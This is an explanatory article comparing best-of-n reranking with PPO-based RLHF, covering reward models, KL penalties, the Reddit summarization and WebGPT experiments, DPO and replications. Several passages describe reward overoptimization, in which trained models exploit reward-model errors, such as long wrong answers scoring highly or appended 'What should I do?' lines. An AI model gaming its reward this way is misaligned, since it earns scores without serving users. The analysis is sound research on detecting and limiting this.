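# Reranking versus RLHF in assistant training: the head-to-head experiments

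## The methods compared and what a fair comparison holds fixed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model behind a chat assistant to give answers that people prefer. Because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, developers collect many human choices between pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices and score any answer. The score has two obvious uses. The assistant can generate several answers to a question and return the one that scores highest, which is called reranking or best-of-n. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to change the assistant's weights so that its ordinary answers score higher.

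Reranking needs no training beyond the reward model, but a system that reranks 64 answers has to generate all 64. Reinforcement learning shifts the extra computation to training, after which the assistant generates only one answer. Several research groups tried both methods between 2020 and 2026, and they did not always find the same one better. Some of the disagreement comes from easily missed differences in experimental setup.

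### From demonstrations to a reward model

Reranking and RLHF begin with the same stages, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still gives as the basic recipe. A pretrained language model only continues text. People write good answers to sample prompts (demonstrations), and supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce similar answers, which yields the starting model. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, called its starting model the behavior-cloned model because it copied recorded human behavior.

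Next, a model writes two answers to one prompt and a person picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give the usual reason for this step in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book. They say that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to demonstrate, and that comparing two candidates is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

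The reward model is typically a language model whose final layer outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained theirs to minimize, on average over the comparisons,

−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. Behind it stands the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is σ of the difference in their scores. Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of one point means a 73% preference. As Liu and colleagues point out, such data pin down only differences. Adding ten points to every score would fit the human choices equally well, so a reward of 2 means nothing until someone says what scores zero. (Stiennon and colleagues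 set the zero at the average score of the human-written summaries in their dataset.)

### Three ways to use the score

Best-of-n is the simplest method and doesn't change the model's weights. For each question x, the system draws n answers independently from the starting model, scores each answer y with the reward r(x, y), and returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so stretching or squeezing the reward scale doesn't change which answer is returned.

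Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, also called expert iteration, runs the same draw-and-score step in advance on a set of training prompts, then uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to produce the selected answers directly. Lambert describes the scoring as filling in a table of rewards with one row per prompt and one column per sampled answer. Developers usually select the top answer in each row. Another rule selects the highest scores in the whole table. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, that rule keeps two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. The second rule looks less reliable because people compared only answers to the same prompt, which gives little evidence of how scores compare across prompts. On tasks with checkable answers, such as arithmetic, developers can keep the correct answers and do without a learned reward. Either way,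 the finished assistant writes one answer per question, as it would after reinforcement learning.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm in most early RLHF, works in a loop:

1. The current model writes an answer to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each complete answer, and the training code subtracts a penalty for drift away from the starting model.
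3. A further network, the value function, supplies a prediction of the reward, and the code computes how far each answer beat the prediction or fell short of it.
4. An update to the weights makes the words of better-than-predicted answers more probable and those of worse ones less so. PPO limits the size of each update, which keeps one odd batch from wrecking the model.
5. The updated model writes the next batch.

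The reward that enters step 3 is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)],

where π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability under the starting model. Averaged over the trained model's own answers, the log-ratio is the KL divergence, a measure in nats (units of the natural logarithm) of how far one distribution of answers has moved from another. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from collapsing onto a single style of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the kind on which the reward model was trained, where its scores deserve some trust.

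The coefficient β sets how heavily drift is penalized, and it can be low. Nakano and colleagues used 0.02, so the penalty for drifting ten nats was 0.2 points of reward, a difference that corresponds to the higher-scoring answer being preferred about 55% of the time. They relied partly on stopping training early to limit drift.

The exact solution to PPO's optimization problem gives each answer a probability proportional to π_SFT(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β), which is the starting model's probability reweighted by the exponentiated score. A large β leaves the starting model almost unchanged, and a β near zero puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring answer. The scale of the reward does matter here, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. PPO only approximates this solution, and how well it does so depends on settings that best-of-n does not have.

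*Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's family of open chat models, distinguishes fine-tuning on selected answers from PPO in terms of breadth and depth. Fine-tuning on selected answers explores many answers per prompt, all from the same fixed model, while PPO samples one answer per prompt from a model that already includes the previous update. The paper notes that this difference becomes less clear when the sample-and-fine-tune cycle is repeated with the newly updated model each time. Much recent work replaces PPO with GRPO, a related method that drops the value function and compares each sampled answer with the others drawn for the same prompt, which gives reinforcement learning some breadth too.

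### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

The literature uses "rejection sampling" for two of these procedures. Nakano and colleagues used it for best-of-n and stressed that the method required no additional training. *Llama 2* uses it for fine-tuning on the selected answers, as does *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which the reward model selected the best of typically 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and that answer went into the fine-tuning data. The term comes from computational statistics, where it means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample and discarding the draws that fail a test.

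The shared name still causes confusion. Lambert separates the two procedures clearly, yet the same chapter lists WebGPT among the works that use rejection sampling in the fine-tuning sense. A reader told that "rejection sampling beat PPO" has to check whether the winning system generated one answer per question or 64 at test time. The names "best-of-n" (or "reranking") and "rejection-sampling fine-tuning" avoid this ambiguity.

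### Distance from the starting model

Best-of-n changes no weights, but the answers that reach the user no longer follow the starting model's distribution, so KL divergence applies to it as well. Stiennon and colleagues gave the formula in a footnote:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the starting model, let u be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. For a single random draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density. Because the average of log u there is −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. That gives 1.2 nats for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512, so each eightfold increase in the number of answers adds only about two nats.

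Researchers used the formula for years to plot quality against distance from the starting model for best-of-n and PPO on the same chart. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence, not its exact value. The derivation above treats u as continuous, which assumes that no single answer has a noticeable probability. Their counterexample is a model with two possible answers, each with probability one half. However large n grows, best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.2 nats at n = 64 and keeps increasing with n.

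For long answers the error is tiny. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the likeliest single answer. With n = 64 and no answer likelier than one in a million, that is less than 0.01 nats. The formula fails when the same answer appears repeatedly among the n, as with yes-or-no questions or very low sampling temperatures. Because the formula never undershoots, the older charts may have placed best-of-n too far from the starting model, but not too close. If best-of-n gained more quality per nat than PPO on one of those charts, it would look no worse after the correction.

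### A case where the best of four is the wrong one

KL divergence measures how far a method has moved from the starting model, and the reward is the reward model's score for the result, but neither directly measures quality. Suppose someone asks why the Moon looks bigger near the horizon, and the starting model writes four answers. The last column shows the mark out of ten that a careful expert would give each answer. All the numbers are invented.

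| Answer | Reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| A: short and correct (an illusion; a photograph shows the same size) | 1.1 | 8 |
| B: long, confident and wrong (the atmosphere acts as a lens) | 2.0 | 3 |
| C: correct, but buried in digressions | 0.8 | 6 |
| D: declines to answer | −0.5 | 2 |

Best-of-4 returns B. The reward model scores B 0.9 points above A, which predicts that 71% of people would choose B over A, but that prediction is wrong for this question. An answer picked at random would average 4.75 in quality, so reranking did worse here than no reranking.

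Smaller values of n fare better. Averaging over every possible pair and every possible trio from the same four answers gives this:

| n | Average reward of the returned answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 4.75 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 5.17 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

Nakano and colleagues averaged over subsets to estimate the performance of best-of-n for many values of n from one pool of samples. As n grows, the reward keeps rising, while quality rises and then falls, which is called overoptimization. A larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that the reward model overrates, and best-of-n selects for such answers.

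Reinforcement learning has the same weakness. If the starting model could write only these four answers, each equally often, the closed-form solution at β = 1 would produce B 56% of the time, with an average quality of 4.6. At β = 0.5 it would produce B 79% of the time, and average quality would drop to 3.9. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning would add B to the training data. With best-of-n, switching to a better reward model fixes the problem immediately, but a model already trained to favor B needs retraining.

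### What has to match

The reliability of a comparison between reranking and RLHF depends on how closely the two arms match. The experiment needs to hold eight things equal across the arms and report any that it cannot.

- The starting model. If PPO begins from a stronger checkpoint than the one best-of-n samples from, the result partly compares checkpoints, and a badly tuned baseline makes any addition look good. Nakano and colleagues found that tuning the baseline's training length and sampling temperature closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and reinforcement learning.
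- The reward model, including the origin of its training data. Scores are most reliable on answers like those that people compared, so a reward model trained mostly on one method's answers favors that method. Meta's team collected new comparisons before each round of tuning because, according to *Llama 2*, accuracy can drop quickly on a new model's answers.
- The prompts. PPO and fine-tuning learn from a particular set of prompts and can lose ground on test questions unlike them, while best-of-n makes its selection afresh for each question; overlap between training and test prompts tilts the result the other way. Nakano and colleagues kept separate question sets for demonstrations, reward modeling and reinforcement learning.
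- Tuning effort. PPO has a dozen or so settings and best-of-n has little besides n and the temperature, so a hurried experiment penalizes PPO, and a long search that reports only its luckiest run flatters it.
- Sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At temperature zero all n answers are identical and reranking does nothing, yet Stiennon and colleagues found that zero gave the best single summaries. The best setting also moves with training: in *Llama 2* the model after RLHF needed a temperature of 1.2 to 1.3 to get the highest top reward from 10 to 100 samples. One shared temperature can therefore handicap either side.
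- Inference compute, the computation spent on answering one question after training is over. Best-of-64 writes and scores 64 answers where the PPO model writes one, and some of its lead may come from that alone; Nakano and colleagues worked out how many samples were worth their cost.
- The judge. If the judge is the reward model that did the selecting, best-of-n can hardly lose. Beirami and colleagues put the ceiling on its win rate (the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its answer) against a single draw from the starting model at n/(n + 1), or 98% for n = 64. A separately trained reward model is safer but can still be uneven between methods: the one that Nakano and colleagues used as a second judge predicted human preference well for reranked answers, and they did not vouch for it on answers from reinforcement learning.
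- Answer length. People and reward models both tend to favor longer answers, so a method that drifts towards length collects wins that have little to do with content. Stiennon and colleagues put about a third of their larger model's advantage over supervised learning down to length.

Inference compute is the hardest of these to equalize, because there are two sensible ways to do it. Allowing each method one answer is fair for a product that must use little compute per response, but it rules out reranking. Allowing each method n answers means the PPO model gets reranking too, which tests whether reinforcement learning adds anything on top. The most informative design compares the starting model and the PPO model, each with and without best-of-n. This design can also reveal a drawback of PPO that a test with single answers would miss, which is that training narrows the range of answers a model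 gives and so leaves less variety for reranking to select from.

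## Summarizing Reddit posts, 2020

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tested best-of-n and PPO on one task with the same reward model. Their PPO results became famous, but they compared the two methods only in a few sentences near the end of a long appendix, without reporting the underlying numbers.

The task was to summarize a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), so the site offered many free demonstrations. The researchers started with about three million posts and kept 123,169, all with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They chose this narrow range to limit the effect of length on people's judgments. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships, so the task was rather specialized.

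The researchers fine-tuned supervised models of up to 13 billion (13B) parameters and applied PPO at two sizes, 1.3B and 6.7B. They trained the reward models on a pool of human comparisons that grew to 64,832 by the end of the project. The labelers were contractors whom the researchers trained closely. On one test set, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

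In the main evaluation, labelers chose between a model's summary and the one the original poster had written. They preferred the 1.3B PPO model's summary 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The 6.7B PPO model did better still. Correcting for length lowered its score by about five points, but labelers still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time. On a seven-point scale, labelers gave the top score to 45% of the 6.7B PPO model's summaries, 20% of those from its supervised counterpart and 23% of the human ones.

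The result showed that a learned reward could make a small model perform well above a much larger one that only imitated people. The evaluation included no best-of-n system, so it didn't show that reinforcement learning was the best way to use the reward. Reranking 64 summaries from the small supervised model might also have beaten the larger model.

### The comparison in the appendix

Stiennon and colleagues had built ten best-of-n systems. These gave the labelers varied summaries to compare and provided a simple way to check whether a higher reward meant a better summary. They reported that people judged best-of-n and PPO summaries to be similar in quality when the two methods had the same average reward, a finding they marked "(not shown)". They added that PPO had moved farther from the starting model.

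Other tables in the appendix give results from labelers' direct comparisons of three best-of-n systems with three PPO models. All six used the same 1.3B starting model and the same 1.3B reward model, which was the next-to-last version.

| Best-of-n system | Distance from starting model | PPO model (by KL coefficient β) | Distance from starting model | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 1.2 nats | 0.10 | 3.8 nats | 752 |
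| Best-of-64 | 3.2 nats | 0.07 | 9.4 nats | 218 |
| Best-of-512 | 5.2 nats | 0.05 | 19.0 nats | 216 |

The researchers don't identify these as the equal-reward pairs, but they matched light optimization with light and heavy with heavy, which suggests it. Within each pair, PPO had moved about three to four times as far as best-of-n.

The summaries can stay ordinary despite the extra distance, because KL divergence counts every change in the probabilities, including changes that don't affect the reward. Suppose a trained model always gives the same summary of a certain post, and the starting model would have written that exact summary once in 178 million tries. The divergence on that post is then 19 nats. An ordinary summary could produce this result, because any particular string of 40 tokens may well be that unlikely. Best-of-n can't narrow its output this sharply, since it can make an answer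 at most n times as likely as it was before. PPO can, because its KL penalty discourages such narrowing but doesn't prevent it. The published figures don't separate this narrowing from real changes in what the summaries said.

The paper reports the number of direct comparisons in the table but not their outcomes. The win rates can be computed from the dataset OpenAI released, where each record contains the two summaries, the names of the systems that wrote them, and the labeler's choice. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) counts the records for each pair of systems but also leaves out the outcomes. Its training and validation counts add up to 1,036 comparisons for best-of-8 against its PPO partner, 557 for best-of-64 and 442 for best-of-512.

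If the labels are independent, the standard errors on those win rates are about 1.6, 2.1 and 2.4 percentage points. The comparisons could therefore detect a 55–45 split in any of the three pairs, but could not distinguish 52–48 from a tie. Labelers agreed with each other only 72% of the time on the training comparisons, so a real difference in quality would produce a fairly small departure from 50%.

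The count should leave out two older pairs. They add more than a thousand comparisons of best-of-n with PPO, but best-of-n used a 6.7B reward model and PPO an earlier 1.3B one, so a pooled win rate would mostly reflect the difference between the reward models. The direct pairs don't cover the final reward model, but the validation data allow an indirect test with it. Going by the systems' names, labelers compared the original posters' summaries with those from best-of-64 in 467 cases, best-of-512 in 439, and the final 1.3B PPO model in 1,141.

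### What matching on reward leaves open

Matching on average reward tests whether PPO was more likely than best-of-n to produce summaries that the reward model overrated. If it had been, people would have liked PPO's summaries less at the same score. They apparently didn't, so the same reward meant about the same quality with either method.

That is mildly surprising given the reward model's training data. The version used for the table was trained on 47,145 comparisons, of which about 16% involved a best-of-n summary and under 6% a PPO summary. All the PPO summaries came from a single lightly trained model, 1.8 nats from its starting point, but the reward model then scored summaries from PPO models as far as 19 nats from theirs. However, "similar quality" is vague, and without the numbers a reader can't tell how large a gap it would cover.

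Equal reward also does not mean equal compute. PPO training used a million sampled summaries. Best-of-512 samples that many after fewer than 2,000 posts, and best-of-8 after 125,000. The true break-even point comes later, because PPO also makes four passes of weight updates over every batch. For the 6.7B model, reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days. Reranking would probably have been the better choice for a researcher with a few thousand posts to summarize, but not for a company summarizing all of Reddit.

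Another gap is length, because the reward models favoured longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues measured this bias by asking people to improve summaries with small edits. When the edit made the summary longer, the 1.3B reward model scored the improved version higher 87% of the time, and a second group of people preferred it 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, the figures were 64% and 76%. Two systems with equal reward could therefore differ in how much of that reward came from length.

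The researchers controlled for length in their main result. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the labeler's choice from which two systems wrote the summaries and the log ratio of the summary lengths, then set that ratio to zero. The same regression would work on the released best-of-n pairs.

The comparison also requires choosing a reward level. Two methods can produce equal quality at every reward level they both reach and still differ in their best quality, because one may allow more optimization before quality starts to fall. Whether they differ depends on how each behaves under heavier optimization.

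### Optimizing harder

Stiennon and colleagues trained PPO models with progressively weaker KL penalties and had labelers compare each model's summaries with the human-written ones. The summaries improved with light training, but with more training, labelers' preference fell behind what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions. The names in the released dataset suggest models at roughly 2, 6, 9, 22, 69 and 260 nats, each with between 740 and 1,084 comparisons against the human summaries. The researchers described the output at the weakest penalty as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, though it still conveyed the gist of the post.

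The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 2048, using the 1.3B supervised model and several scoring rules. One was ROUGE, an older automatic measure of the overlap between a summary and the reference. Reranking by ROUGE stopped helping sooner than reranking by any of the three reward models, and it peaked at a much lower level of human preference. Its results also seemed to get worse much faster after the peak.

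The two experiments don't establish that best-of-n is the safer method, because they barely overlap in how far they move from the starting model. Best-of-2048 is only 6.6 nats away, and reaching 19 nats by reranking would take about 500 million summaries per post. Best-of-n avoids the worst outcomes partly because generating that many summaries is impractical. Comparing the methods at equal distance isn't fair either, since PPO seems to need more distance for the same reward. The experiments do show that PPO could move far into the region where the reward is misleading, and that preventing this required a well-chosen penalty. Later researchers fitted formulas to this rise and fall in quality.

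The reward model could make very specific mistakes. The researchers took human summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories and added "What should I do?" to the end of each, where it made no sense. The 1.3B reward model scored the original above the altered version only 34% of the time, compared with 75% for the 6.7B model. Most of the training posts came from forums where people do ask for advice, so the small model had probably learned to score the question highly wherever it appeared. Both reranking and RLHF would exploit this kind of error, so a larger reward model may matter more than the choice between them.

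None of the ten best-of-n systems drew its summaries from a PPO model, but reranking might have helped less if one had. The 6.7B reward model agreed with labelers 70% of the time when comparing two summaries from the 6.7B supervised model, and 62% of the time when comparing two from the 6.7B PPO model. The labelers also agreed with each other less often on the PPO pairs (60%, against 71%), probably because those summaries were more alike.

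### PPO as a baseline on the same data

The released comparisons made TL;DR a standard test for new training methods, with PPO and best-of-n as baselines. The best-known example is direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023, which trains a model directly on the human choices, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Its developers compared it with both older methods on TL;DR, using GPT-4 to judge each method's summaries against human-written ones. At temperature zero, DPO won about 61% of its comparisons and PPO 57%. DPO's highest win rate also exceeded that of best-of-n, which stopped improving after roughly 64 to 128 samples.

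PPO looks weak in that experiment. When human raters compared its summaries with those of the supervised starting model, the starting model won 43% of 122 comparisons. The standard error is about 4.5 points, so PPO's lead is doubtful. Three years earlier, OpenAI's smallest PPO model had a win rate against human summaries 18 points higher than that of a supervised model ten times its size.

The DPO team normalized the rewards and tuned the settings for PPO on this task, but its dialogue experiment is harder to defend as a test of PPO. There the team used a PPO model that someone else had published, and found no prompt or temperature at which it beat a plain pretrained model. The team then treated best-of-128 as a rough proxy for PPO-level performance. This assumes that the two methods perform about equally well, which is what a comparison between them is meant to test.

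In 2024, Huang and colleagues attempted an open reproduction of OpenAI's PPO results on TL;DR. They used Pythia, a family of public language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds for each size. They succeeded at the two larger sizes, and the models at both sizes beat OpenAI's released 1.3B model. With GPT-3.5 as judge, summaries from their best 6.9B model beat the human summaries nearly 80% of the time.

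The paper lists more than 20 implementation details, and some are easy to get wrong. Many programs use one special token both to mark the end of a text and to pad short texts to a common length. Training ignores padding, so the model never learns to stop, and its summaries run on. The reward model's score is also meaningful only at the end token. Huang and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had dealt with this by giving a fixed score of −1 to any summary without an end token, and did the same. Stiennon and colleagues had found that PPO reached a clearly lower reward when the value function shared its weights with the model in training than when the two were separate.

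Reward whitening is an optional step that rescales the rewards in each batch by their spread. In the replication, it made the summaries shorter and lowered PPO's win rate. Among summaries of similar length, though, the models with and without whitening did about equally well. A team that copied this step from older code could have reported a weaker PPO baseline even though the main change was in length.

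The 1B runs failed in a different way. Two of them drifted about 50 and 85 nats from the starting model, and GPT-3.5 rated their summaries above the human ones less than 20% of the time. Their summaries ran words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". With β at 0.05, a drift of 85 nats reduces the reward by 4.25 points, but these runs still showed a net gain on PPO's objective after this penalty, so PPO had worked as an optimizer. Part of the problem was the 1B reward model, which agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger reward models. Best-of-n with the 1B reward model would probably also have scored poorly with GPT-3.5, though not as badly.

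Huang's 80% and the DPO team's 57% came from different judges with different instructions, so the gap doesn't establish that the earlier PPO was broken. The DPO team told GPT-4 that a good summary is concise. Huang and colleagues adapted that prompt but asked for accuracy, coverage and coherence instead, and their PPO models won more often when they wrote longer summaries. In a direct match between DPO and PPO, DPO won 47% of the time under the DPO team's simpler prompt and 54% under the version that asked for concision, so the change of wording was enough to change the winner. PPO's thin margin over its own starting model is better evidence of a weak baseline, because it doesn't depend on comparing two judges.

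Evidence from other tasks points the same way. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked why PPO did poorly in academic benchmarks when the best-known commercial assistants relied on it. They switched parts of PPO on and off and found three that mattered most:

- Normalizing the advantages, the amounts by which answers beat the value function's predictions, so that they have a standard scale.
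- Using large batches.
- Letting the reference model in the KL penalty slowly follow the model in training, as a moving average of its weights, where the usual method keeps it fixed.

With these features in place, PPO beat DPO in every experiment in the paper, from dialogue to programming. On competition programming problems, the paper's 34B model solved 22.4%, compared with 16.4% for the earlier 41B AlphaCode, when each could submit ten programs chosen from a thousand samples. The moving reference complicates any comparison with best-of-n at equal distance from the starting model, because the penalty no longer ties the PPO model to that starting point. Huang's replication already had the first two features, normalized advantages and large batches (512).

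*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) controlled more variables, using the same base models and preference data for both methods. PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset. With data from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, PPO improved on the supervised model but DPO did not. PPO's average gains over DPO were modest, at 1.3 points for reasoning, 2.9 for coding and 2.3 for safety, and truthfulness tended to fall by 2.5 points.

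These results give a reason to be more skeptical when a paper reports that best-of-n beat PPO than when it reports the reverse, because best-of-n is hard to implement badly, while PPO can lose several points because of a padding token or a small batch. When best-of-n is reported to win, a sensible first check is whether the PPO model clearly beat the model it started from. The results compare DPO with PPO, however, so they don't settle how PPO compares with best-of-n, and they don't prove that any particular earlier baseline contained a mistake.

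## WebGPT, 2021

Stiennon and colleagues had matched best-of-n and PPO on reward and then compared the quality of the summaries. A year later, Nakano and colleagues applied both methods to the same 175B starting model, using the same reward model, and published how often people preferred the answers. Reranking did clearly better, and the systems the team presented as its best used no reinforcement learning.

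### Answering questions with a text browser

Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple answers to questions such as why society treats certain words as bad. A good answer takes a paragraph and needs facts that a language model may not have memorized, so Nakano and colleagues gave GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, a text-only web browser.

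At each step the model read the question, the part of the web page at its current position and an updated summary of its earlier actions, which was its only memory of previous steps. It then wrote one command, such as a Bing search, a click on a link, a scroll down the page or a passage to quote. When the model issued a command to stop, or reached a limit on actions or quoted text, it received the question and its saved quotations and wrote an answer that cited them. A run from the first command to the final answer is called an episode.

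The reward model scored only the final answer and its references. This made the task harder for PPO, which had to assign credit among several dozen commands using a single score at the end of the episode. Best-of-64 avoided this problem because it only had to select the highest-scoring of 64 complete episodes.

People supplied 6,209 demonstrations by answering questions in a graphical version of the same browser, which took about 15 minutes each. They also made 21,548 comparisons between two answers to the same question, which took about ten minutes each. Labelers judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, without researching the facts themselves. About 16,000 comparisons went into the final reward models, and the researchers kept the other 5,500 for evaluation. Labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, about as often as labelers in the summarization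 project.

Each training stage used different questions, so PPO trained on questions that the reward model hadn't seen. Best-of-n also relies on the reward model for unseen questions when it is applied to a new user's question. Neither method could benefit from answers that the reward model had memorized.

### Two win rates and a third they imply

Labelers preferred the answers of the 175B best-of-64 system to single answers from the 175B starting model 68% of the time. For the 175B PPO model the figure was 58%. Nakano and colleagues published no direct match between best-of-64 and PPO, but the Bradley-Terry model gives an estimate. Each win rate converts to a lead in points over the starting model:

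- best-of-64: log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75
- PPO: log(0.58/0.42) = 0.32

The difference is 0.43 points, and σ(0.43) = 0.61, so labelers should prefer best-of-64 to PPO about 61% of the time.

The implied 61% win rate for best-of-64 over PPO assumes that each system has a single strength and that only the difference in strengths matters. If the two methods improved different kinds of questions, or labelers valued different things in the two matches, a direct comparison could give a rate above or below 61%. The implied rate also combines the sampling errors of both published win rates. If each had a standard error of three points, the implied rate would have a standard error of about four and a half, and best-of-64 would be ahead by a little more than two standard errors.

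In the project's scaling tests, which were scored by a second reward model, doubling the number of parameters raised the starting model's score by roughly 0.09 points, and doubling the number of demonstrations raised it by about 0.13. At that rate, PPO's gain of 0.32 points is equivalent to making the model about twelve times larger, though best-of-64 gained more than twice as much as PPO.

The researchers also applied best-of-64 to the PPO model, but the answers were hardly better than those from best-of-64 on the starting model, so they left PPO out of their final systems. DeepMind ran a similar test with GopherCite the following year.

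### More attempts and more web pages

Nakano and colleagues offered four possible reasons for the result. The simplest is that best-of-64 used far more inference compute. In *WebGLM*, a paper on a cheaper rival system, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) estimated that the 175B model needed about 29 seconds to write the browsing commands for one question. At that rate, 64 episodes would take about 31 minutes of model time, though they can run in parallel.

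By a rough calculation, best-of-n probably needed only a fraction of that compute to match PPO, about four answers per question or fewer instead of 64. This assumes that the gain from reranking is proportional to the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution, which is 2.34 standard deviations above the mean for n = 64 and 1.03 for n = 4. Scaling down the 0.75-point gain of best-of-64 gives best-of-4 a gain of 0.33 points, or a 58% preference over the starting model, the same as PPO's. Best-of-4 would do better than this if errors in the reward model were already reducing the gain at n = 64. OpenAI's 2022 blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* reported that even best-of-4 had given a significant boost.

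Extra compute can't explain why PPO added so little when both models got 64 attempts. The researchers suggested two reasons: both methods optimize against the same reward model, and PPO lowers entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are, which leaves reranking less variety to work with. Under the same normal approximation, the spread in quality among PPO's answers would have to shrink by about 43% to cancel its initial advantage. The paper gives no entropy figures to check this against, and a smaller loss of variety combined with some overoptimization would have the same effect.

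Another suggested reason is that a model has to choose a search query or a link before it knows what the page contains. PPO can teach it which choices tend to work, but not what a particular link will contain for a new question. Best-of-n tries many routes and judges them after seeing the results. According to the WebGLM paper, the 175B model made about four searches and seven link clicks per episode, so 64 episodes would make around 245 searches and 445 page visits, many of them repeats. OpenAI offered this explanation in its 2022 post, qualified with "perhaps in part".

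The PPO setup suggests that hindsight about web pages was only part of reranking's advantage. After each training episode, the model wrote 15 more answers from the same quotations, which made PPO about twice as sample-efficient. Nakano and colleagues tried this because the answering step explained slightly more of the variation in reward than browsing did, despite taking far fewer steps. If the two accounted for equal shares of the variation, reranking 64 answers written from a single set of quotations would keep about 70% of the gain (the square root of one half). That is 0.53 points, or a 63% preference over the starting model, which is still ahead of PPO. Browsing once, writing 64 answers and picking the best would have tested this directly with much less compute than full best-of-64, but the paper doesn't report that experiment.

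### Whose answers trained the reward model

Nakano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout the project, and most of the compared answers came from the starting model or from best-of-n. They suggested that this may have made the reward model more robust to overoptimization by best-of-n than by PPO.

Training corrects a reward model's mistake only if the comparisons include answers that expose it. Suppose the reward model badly overrates a kind of answer that the starting model writes once in a million attempts. The comparisons will almost certainly contain no example. Best-of-64 will return such an answer at most 64 times in a million, but PPO can learn to write one every time if it samples one during training. The 175B PPO model ended about 12 nats from the starting model, so its episodes were, on a geometric average, about 160,000 times more likely under it than under the starting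 model. As with the summaries, part of that factor may reflect harmless narrowing.

A reward model "favors" the method that supplied its training samples in the sense that it scores that method's answers more accurately, though not necessarily higher. A gain in reward for that method is therefore more likely to be a gain in quality. A method that didn't supply training samples may get higher scores for worse answers, and an evaluation that used the same reward model as judge would then overrate it. In WebGPT people judged the answers, so the mismatch would show up as a disappointing win rate for PPO.

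Later work supports the mechanism. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states it formally. A reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly can only approximate them, and training finds the approximation that works best on the starting model's answers. Once PPO has changed the answers, a different approximation would work better, but even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's answers wouldn't reveal it. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) makes a matching recommendation, based on theory, to collect comparisons closer to the trained model's own answers.

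*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that keeps adapting the reward model to the current model's answers while PPO runs. When tested on whether it correctly complied with or refused each request, the model improved faster and generalized better than with a fixed reward model. The most direct comparison is in *RewardBench 2* (2025), which tested the same reward models in best-of-n and in PPO. Reward models that were poorly matched to the model in training, or that had learned from a different kind of prompt, did well at picking the best of n answers but lagged behind in PPO.

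PPO summaries were also rare in the summarization project's comparisons, yet people found PPO and best-of-n similar at equal reward, which is a reason for caution. Both results can be right, because a researched answer with citations can mislead a labeler about its quality in more ways than a short summary of a text the labeler can read. WebGPT's second reward model was reliable on best-of-n answers, a finding the researchers didn't extend to PPO answers. This fits their explanation, but it would also fit if PPO had over-optimized a reward model trained on balanced data. To separate these explanations, the team would have had to add PPO answers to the comparisons, retrain the reward model and run PPO again.

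### Tuning PPO and tuning the starting model

The last of the four reasons was that PPO, unlike best-of-n, needs tuning. Nakano and colleagues used human evaluations sparingly for tuning because the evaluations were noisy and expensive, and a single PPO iteration took several hours. They found that the learning rate mattered most and left most other settings unchanged.

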